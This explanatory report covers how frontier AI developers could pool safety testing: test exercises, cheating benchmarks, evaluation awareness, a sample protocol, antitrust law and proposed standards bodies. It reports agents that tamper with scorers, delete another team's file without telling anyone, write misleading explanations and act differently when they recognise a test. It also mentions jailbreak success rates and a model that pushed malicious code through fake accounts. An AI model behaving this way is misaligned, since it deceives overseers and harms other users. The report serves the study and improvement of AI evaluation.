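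American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint exercise in November 2024. They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts missing from a text it was given, and on its command of several languages. NIST reported that small differences in method and the way each site hosted the model affected the results. Llama's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, so testers can run their own copy or rent one, and these copies can differ in default settings or numerical precision.

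The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The institutes gave translated prompts to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. They used both AI and human graders, and concluded that people still needed to check the AI graders' work. In July 2025 they moved on to testing agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the hacking tests. The participants cared more about finding problems in the testing method than about ranking the models.

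In July 2026 the members met in Seoul with companies and civil society groups, and the network completed its first guidance on best practice. Such guidance has to come before any ranking. If institutes that wanted to agree got different scores for the same public model, four rival companies, each with its own secret model, would need much stricter rules to produce comparable scores.

### Tests already in use

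MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released AILuminate in December 2024. It has about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Half are public, for practice, and half are hidden and used for grading. A set of AI models grades the answers, and each tested model gets one of five marks from "poor" to "excellent". For the top mark, fewer than one answer in 1,000 may break the rules. The other marks depend on how the model compares with a reference made from openly available models. A middle mark therefore means the model is about as safe as the reference, which is reassuring only if the reference is safe. AILuminate was built around single questions and answers, so it is little help in judging agents that work for hours.

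Biology raises a separate problem, because a full description of a test could help someone make a weapon, while a score alone does not let another developer repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum addressed disclosure in a March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Common reporting tiers would help readers understand what each company had done, but companies could follow them and still run different tests. The Forum later assembled data on dual-use biology and hacking requests, which could bring its members closer to a common test.

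Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its test of cheating has drawn the most attention. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that agents face 25 scenarios in 11 settings, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scorer or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

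The 20 models' cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A single scenario could account for almost all of the gap between them and Astra, but Gemini must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 to reach 62.8 per cent.

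Another test clearly separates the two Claude models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent on a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is still building. The two tests' results may both be right, because "cheating rate" has no fixed meaning until testers agree on the scenarios.

| Scheme | Who designs it | Who runs it | Who pays |
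|---|---|---|---|
| Government network's exercises | The member institutes | The institutes, each at its own site | Their governments |
| AILuminate | MLCommons working groups | MLCommons | Its members and sponsors |
| Biology reporting tiers | Frontier Model Forum | Each developer, for its own results | The Forum's member companies |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Apparently Gray Swan, though developers have sponsored its competitions |

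Those competitions supply attacks for the tracker's tests. In the latest, in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8 per cent of which succeeded. The models stay anonymous, which makes favouritism harder, but some of the companies that Gray Swan grades have helped pay for part of its material.

### Will developers train on the test?

A model that has seen an evaluation's questions in training can score well without being safer. Models can see the questions by accident, because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

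If a tester sends hidden questions to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can record them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind tried to prevent this with a test that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call double-blind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The test runs in a cryptographically protected environment, so the developer does not see the questions and the tester cannot copy the model. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*), which is a small, older model. An agent that needs many tools for several hours would probably be harder to run in such an environment.

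Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes and developers from studying the failures. A shared body could replace a third of its questions every year and publish the ones it retires. It would then have to work out whether a change in scores came from the models or from the new questions. Retesting an open-weight model, whose files anyone can keep unchanged, would help. If that model failed 20 per cent of last year's questions and fails 30 per cent of this year's, the new set is harder, and readers can allow for that when comparing other models' scores.

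Companies can also tune a model to a test without seeing its questions. If developers know that a test concerns deleted files, they can train their agents to be careful only with files. Changing the kinds of task as well as the wording makes this less useful. Developers should also compare test scores with the incidents they record in ordinary use. If scores improve for two years but incidents don't become less frequent or less serious, the test has probably stopped measuring what people care about.

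### One test, one blind spot

If all developers use the same test, they can all overlook the same flaw. Suppose the test catches 80 per cent of serious flaws, so that all four companies miss the other 20 per cent. Two different tests that each catch 70 per cent would together miss only 9 per cent, provided that they miss flaws independently. If both missed the same flaws, they would together miss 30 per cent, which is worse than the single test.

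A sensible approach is for each company to run a small common test alongside its own tests. The common test makes scores comparable, which the long split over Wilms' tumour showed is hard without a shared standard. The companies' own tests leave room to try unusual ideas. Running both costs more, but most of the extra expense is computing time, which frontier developers can afford.

Central grading involves a similar choice. It removes differences between lenient and strict companies and stops a company from grading its own model, but one bad grader would make every score unreliable. When peralice first skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the model's code. A central panel would have to read the code and the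 record of actions, and test its own graders on cases with known answers.

### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is the most serious objection to shared testing, because secret questions and careful grading do not remove it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. AISI also found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One common way to monitor an agent is to have another model read its written reasoning, but this may miss any suspicion of being tested that the agent doesn't write down.

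A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual, so suspicion alone doesn't make a test useless. Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that this awareness affects what they do. A judge scored each test conversation from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness was connected to a particular choice or action. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43 per cent of conversations with Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much.

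A small experiment by peralice measured the effect by giving agents a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheats less than the older one, by 23 points without the line announcing the test and by 46 points with it. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about how much Anthropic had improved its model simply because one of them announced the test. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings tentative, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Because such measurements are expensive, peralice tried only one added line, but a shared evaluation could budget for the same comparison.

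It can't settle the matter, though, because a model that recognises a test without being told would behave well both times, and the two scores would match. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a similar hacking exercise, but Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

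Pooling does not help when models recognise a test, since 9,000 runs of it are no more trustworthy than 90. A famous shared test might even be easier to recognise than a private one. Testers can make tasks more like real work and, where developers allow it, look at the models' internal activity. They should also treat a good score as weaker evidence than a bad one, because if a model cheats even when it has probably recognised the test, there is good reason to worry about how it behaves outside testing.

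### A sample protocol for four developers

The protocol below measures how often an agent breaks a stated rule when a forbidden shortcut would help it finish its task. The numbers are illustrative. The testing office does the job of a cooperative group's data centre.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Models | The newest released agent from each of four developers, plus one unchanged open-weight model as a reference. The office records exact versions |
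| Tasks | 450 office jobs and programming jobs, each with a forbidden shortcut. The agent may always report that it cannot finish |
| Secrecy | Outside testers write the tasks. Developers comment on the rules but do not see the tasks. The office publishes and replaces a third each year |
| Tools | The same files and programs for every agent, on computers without internet access |
| Safeguards | The ones that ordinary customers get |
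| Prompts | Two versions, identical except for one line telling the agent that this is a test |
| Attempts | Two runs of each task under each version: 1,800 per model and 9,000 in all |
| Budget | At most four hours and $20 of computing per run |
| Registration | The office logs every run before it starts |
| Main result | The share of runs without the extra line in which the agent breaks a rule, whether or not it finishes |
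| Grading | An AI grader flags possible breaches. Two people who do not know which model they are judging read every flagged run and a random tenth of the rest, and a third person settles disagreements |
| Stopping | The office completes every run unless an agent affects an outside system. It repeats a run only if the testing software failed, and decides this before grading |
| Publication | All scores appear on the same day, within 60 days. Developers may correct facts but may not withdraw |

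The ban on internet access is a response to the break-ins of 2026. The British institute, AISI, paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, including tighter internet controls and live monitoring. The testing office would also need live monitoring, with someone on duty who can halt a run.

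The protocol needs 450 tasks to distinguish a model that breaks rules in 10 per cent of runs from one that does so in 5 per cent. Comparing four developers in pairs takes six comparisons, and each must meet a stricter standard to keep the overall risk of a false alarm to no more than 5 per cent. At that standard, the usual sample-size formula gives about 670 independent runs per model. Running each task twice produces 900 runs for each main result. With a correlation of 0.30 between the two runs of a task, these are equivalent to about 690 independent runs.

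At the maximum budget, the computing would cost $180,000. If the grader flagged one run in ten, people would have to read about 1,700 runs. With two readers per run and 20 minutes per reading, that would take about 1,140 hours, or roughly seven months of work for one person. A team of seven could finish in a month, before most of the models went out of date.

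## Does antitrust law let rivals pool their safety testing?

The sample protocol would have four rivals agree on a test, a grader and a publication date. American courts scrutinize agreements between rivals, but they would probably accept this one. Existing law lets developers warn each other about flaws and run a common test, as long as they don't discuss prices or product plans. The legal risk grows if they agree on a score that a model must reach before release, and it is greatest if they agree to slow down, which was the subject of most of the public argument in 2026.

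### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

A few kinds of agreement between rivals are illegal *per se*, meaning that once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court does not ask why the rivals made it. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that limits on output include limits on developing a product or making it available.

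Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, perhaps by giving customers a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well. These cases are slow and expensive, but defendants often win them.

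A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damage, and each member of an illegal agreement is liable for the whole sum. Suppose an agreement cost ten million subscribers a dollar a month each for a year. The loss would be $120 million, the court would award $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an agreement even if they expect to win in court.

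Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer does not violate it by holding back its own model after a bad test result without promising its rivals anything.

### Why safety alone is not a defence

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and so endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

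The justices knew that a badly designed bridge can kill people, but a court could not consider whether competition was good for engineering, because Congress had already decided that markets should be competitive. AI developers who agreed to slow down would face the same difficulty if they argued that the race between them was itself dangerous.

Rival developers could defend a joint test more easily, because it can improve competition. If customers can compare how often two agents break rules, they can choose the safer one, and its developer benefits from making it safe.

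Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI than it was towards engineering, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

### From a shared warning to a shared slowdown

| Act | Example | Legal risk in the US | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | One developer tells the others about a new jailbreak | Low | The talk turns to launch dates or prices |
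| Common test | Four developers take the same test and publish the scores | Low, if the test is fair and open | Members design it to make an outsider look bad |
| Shared pass mark for release | Nobody releases an agent that breaks rules in more than 5 per cent of runs | Uncertain | It keeps products off the market and may shut out smaller rivals |
| Delay or slowdown | Nobody trains a larger model before July | High | A court treats it as a limit on output, illegal in itself |

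Warnings about flaws are technical and rarely contain information that would help companies coordinate prices, and the Frontier Model Forum reduces the risk further by limiting their use. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks and software flaws without antitrust liability, although it expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Lawyers could dispute whether a jailbreak counts as a software flaw under the Act.

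A shared test can harm competition if one competitor controls it. In the 1970s an executive at a maker of boiler safety devices also helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped write a letter in the society's name that cast doubt on the safety of a rival's device, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI testing body would therefore need graders with no stake in the result, and it should let any developer take the test, not just the largest four.

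A shared pass mark is harder to defend because it decides which products reach the market. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused its heater a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. It also said that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, even though the manufacturer was only one small company.

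Developers can avoid much of the antitrust risk by publishing scores without promising to act on them. Each customer could then set its own pass mark, and each developer could decide alone whether to release a model.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a scheme that shows how testing can turn into a slowdown. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

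- If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop.
- If they sign a formal agreement to stop, a court could condemn it as a limit on output.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.

The scheme needs firm promises, checks and penalties to work, and a plaintiff could use all of these to prove an illegal agreement.

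Pooled safety work can also make products less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers settled that year without admitting the allegation. AI developers could do something similar if they agreed not to exceed a common safety standard.

### Routes open now

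The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is probably the best fit for pooled testing. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to encourage rivals to do research together. Under the act, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, they also avoid triple damages. In the earlier example, they would owe $120 million instead of $360 million.

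The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. It generally excludes exchanges of price or cost data that are not necessary for the research, and agreements that restrict the products members sell. Joint red-teaming could therefore qualify, but an agreement to delay a product would not. The government publishes the members' names and the purpose of the venture.

At least one frontier developer, Google, has used this route. It was a founding member of MLCommons, which registered under the act in 2020. MLCommons now runs the AILuminate safety test, but it registered before it began that test, and a registration protects only the activities it describes.

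Congress extended the act to standards bodies in 2004. A body that registers avoids triple damages for writing a standard or checking products against it, provided its procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The companies that take part do not get this protection. A standards authority that three large developers ran by themselves might not qualify.

Companies can also ask the government to review a plan in advance. The Justice Department answers with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can issue an advisory opinion. Neither stops a customer or a state from suing.

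The Justice Department can move quickly. During the pandemic it promised to answer Covid-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In July 2020 it cleared a plan by Eli Lilly, Amgen, AstraZeneca and other drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. The companies agreed not to exchange prices.

The department publishes its letters, and in November 2026 antitrust experts were still recommending that AI developers seek one, so the companies had probably not obtained one for safety coordination. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that developers have more room to coordinate than the debate over an exemption suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

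### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. An agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they break the rules.

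Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a common standard normally raises no problem if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A common safety test could meet all these conditions, but a binding pass mark would fail the last one. The companies would then have to show that the pass mark met the treaty's four conditions for an exemption.

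The European Commission has punished an agreement to hold back a safer technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had also worked together on common parts and software, and the Commission told them that this raised no concerns. AI developers could expect a similar distinction between building a test together and agreeing how far or how fast to develop their products.

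### The dispute of 2026

In March 2026 Felstead argued that uncertainty about antitrust law was discouraging safety cooperation, and suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC issue new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies had withdrawn their old guidelines in December 2024. They later opened a public inquiry into new ones, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI developers.

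Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies earlier in the year. It was in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as a law it has to pass. Gold described the effort in the past tense, which suggests that the clause was no longer in the bill by then.

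On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The two carry very different legal risks, but Amodei made them part of the same step. He acknowledged that some coordination would need government support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with the proposals the same day.

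Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September with what he said was his personal opinion, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought that companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time wanted to protect themselves from newcomers. A month earlier, he had called competition between model developers healthy and cited their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to slow those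 releases would weaken the competition he had praised.

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several AI companies about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

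The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, showing that rivals behaved alike is not enough. The companies could say that three executives merely welcomed an essay. The plaintiffs could answer that Amodei made an offer and the others accepted it in public. The plaintiffs will also have to show that subscribers lost something.

The suit does not challenge joint testing. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

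Congress seemed unlikely to help. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had said at a recent hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies work together under an exemption. By early October the administration had also dismissed the idea, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" here means large companies trying to keep competitors out. Cohere, a smaller developer, has made a related charge of cartel behaviour. Law360 described the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei had publicly requested.

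### Exemption, guidance or existing law?

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published answers from unnamed antitrust experts. It had asked them about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their answers are only indirect evidence about joint testing. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help.

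| Position | Main argument | Testing or slowing down? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption needed | Fear of lawsuits stops companies from cooperating | Both for Amodei, though the need is far greater for a slowdown |
| Guidance is enough | Agencies can set limits and change them as the technology changes | The experts were asked about slowing down, but letters suit testing better |
| Existing law is enough | The rule of reason can separate honest safety work from collusion | Mainly testing and standards |
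| Talks need public oversight | Private companies should not set the terms of AI safety by themselves | Mainly slowing down |

The case for an exemption is strongest for a slowdown, since guidance cannot stop private suits. One of the Chamber's experts wanted either an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. But several worried that Congress would write a bad law or one that soon went out of date.

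Those who preferred guidance disagreed about what it should allow. One recommended that agencies answer requests for letters quickly, and warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. This warning applies directly to a shared test. Another thought that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited the engineers' case. That argument matters for a slowdown, but it has little bearing on a test that leaves every company free to release what it likes.

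People can oppose an antitrust exemption without trusting the companies. Among those who thought existing law was enough, one suggested that a standards body could deal with safety. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models before release, because developers had shown that they lacked the incentives to keep people safe.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but argues that until Washington has better leadership, safety talks can go ahead with the right structure. The lawyer leading the September suit went further, saying AI could "kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety.

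The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, with federal officials overseeing their meetings. The companies then have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the government would first have to find a threat to national defence, and an administration that accuses the companies of trying to shut out competitors may not want to give them that protection.

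Developers could register a joint venture for testing and ask for a business review letter without waiting for Congress. They should keep that request separate from any plan to slow AI development, so that officials who oppose a slowdown have less reason to reject the testing.

Felstead thinks the cleanest way to arrange a slowdown would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) similarly proposes legislation requiring testing, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development.

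## Who should run and pay for a shared testing body?

Any one of the four developers in the sample protocol could pay for the whole test. A permanent body with many tests and its own experts would cost far more, but control would still be a bigger problem than money. Whoever pays for the body may expect a say in its tests and in what it publishes about them.

Three existing arrangements divide funding and control differently. In childhood cancer research, the government pays and doctors run the science. American stockbrokers pay for their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that a federal agency supervises. The US government tests some AI models itself, through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

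| Question | Childhood cancer group | FINRA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tests or rules? | Committees of member doctors, subject to NCI approval | FINRA, subject to federal approval | Government scientists |
| Who sees the results first? | The data centre and an independent monitoring board | FINRA's examiners, and the federal agency if it asks | Government staff and usually the developer |
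| Who may publish? | The group, when a study is ready | FINRA, which announces penalties but keeps routine inspection reports private | The government |
| Who can punish? | The group or the NCI, by suspending a hospital | FINRA, by fining, suspending or expelling a firm | Not CAISI, though its parent department can restrict exports |
| Who pays? | Mostly the NCI | Member firms, through fees | Taxpayers |

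A public funder would have less influence over frontier developers than the NCI has over hospitals. But it could still fund the testing office, so that the people who grade a model would not depend on its developer for their salaries.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the testers. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't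 tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, and pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model.

### Demis Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI on the model of FINRA. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a process that would start as voluntary and become compulsory:

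1. The body chooses a set of capability benchmarks and a threshold. Any model above the threshold counts as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
2. Developers of such models voluntarily share them with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
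4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can release it in the United States.

Under Hassabis's proposal, the industry would provide most of the money. The body would at first design its tests in consultation with the developers and update them perhaps every quarter, and would later write hidden tests of its own. Hassabis also wanted it to be able to coordinate a slowdown, the function with the greatest antitrust risk.

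The essay proposes board seats for independent experts and open-source developers. Hassabis went further in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), where he envisaged a board with an independent majority. He also hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

Thirty days is a tight limit. In the sample protocol, people spend about 230 hours reading each model's runs. The industry releases a model almost every week, so if every release needed a review, this one narrow test would require about six full-time readers. Hassabis wants tests for several kinds of danger. Many releases are probably minor updates, but somebody would have to decide which ones count as new models. A developer whose model failed on day 29 would have only one day left to fix the problem or postpone the launch.

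FINRA has two advantages that the proposed body would lack at first. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that dislikes its inspections cannot simply leave. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also supervises FINRA and can reject its rules and overturn its penalties. Under Hassabis's plan, developers could refuse a review until the government made it compulsory. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a precise timetable for ending that stage. Without a timetable, the companies could go on saying that the tests weren't ready.

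Despite its powers, FINRA has faced complaints that it is too soft on the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought FINRA should label as "restricted", its term for high-risk firms, but FINRA applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG's clients have an interest in such findings, but if even a few of the 13 belonged on the list, it is hard to explain why FINRA restricted none.

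To illustrate Bennett's complaint, suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping a safety test, and the regulator catches one such case in ten. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. A much smaller fine might not matter to a frontier developer, so the power to delay a release would probably be a stronger deterrent.

Hassabis's rivals mostly welcomed his idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and both Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar and usually opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for such a body under the SEC.

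### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

That plan stalled, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go ahead without the government. They tentatively named their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. The name, planned functions and timetable come from unnamed people quoted or cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

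The fullest accessible summary of their account is in Chinese, in 华尔街见闻's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026). It lists four main functions:

- SAFA would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific practices.
- It would set qualifications for independent auditors.

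The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to supplement its tests, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. Membership was also open, and Stan found no account of how SAFA would enforce its rules. A company that failed an audit might therefore face only embarrassment, or no penalty at all if SAFA kept the results private.

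Sources differ slightly on why federal oversight was lost. Stan reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. In the Chinese account, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House, in that account, then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. Both versions could be true, since the executives' opposition could easily have weakened support for the order. SAFA would begin without a federal agency overseeing it, unlike FINRA or the nuclear industry's institute.

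The choice of leaders also raises questions about independence. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June and was previously a partner at the investment firm a16z. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted some of the people under discussion. Barnes and Christiano are obvious candidates because few people know the subject as well, but METR could end up working under auditing rules that its chief executive helped write. SAFA would need strict rules about when advisers must recuse themselves.

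The companies aimed to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The detailed reports date from late September, and no launch was publicly known by 5 December.

### What the government already tests

CAISI tests models mainly for dangers to national security, such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but it does need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model on the company's computers.

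Under the June 2026 executive order, that cooperation is voluntary and can begin up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, and released it publicly after negotiations and testing with the department.

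The government can punish a developer far more severely than SAFA could, but it acted without published tests or a pass mark. Hassabis called the episode a wake-up call in Axios and used it to argue for a permanent body. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot judge the tests' quality, and developers cannot prepare for them.

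A government tester is independent of the companies but exposed to politics. The administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Kahn reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that CAISI was losing influence to other parts of the government. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, took over temporarily. If a past job at a frontier developer disqualifies people, CAISI will struggle to find a director who knows how frontier models work. Secure long-term funding would help, but even a popular public funder can face deep proposed cuts, as NCI did with the 2026 budget.

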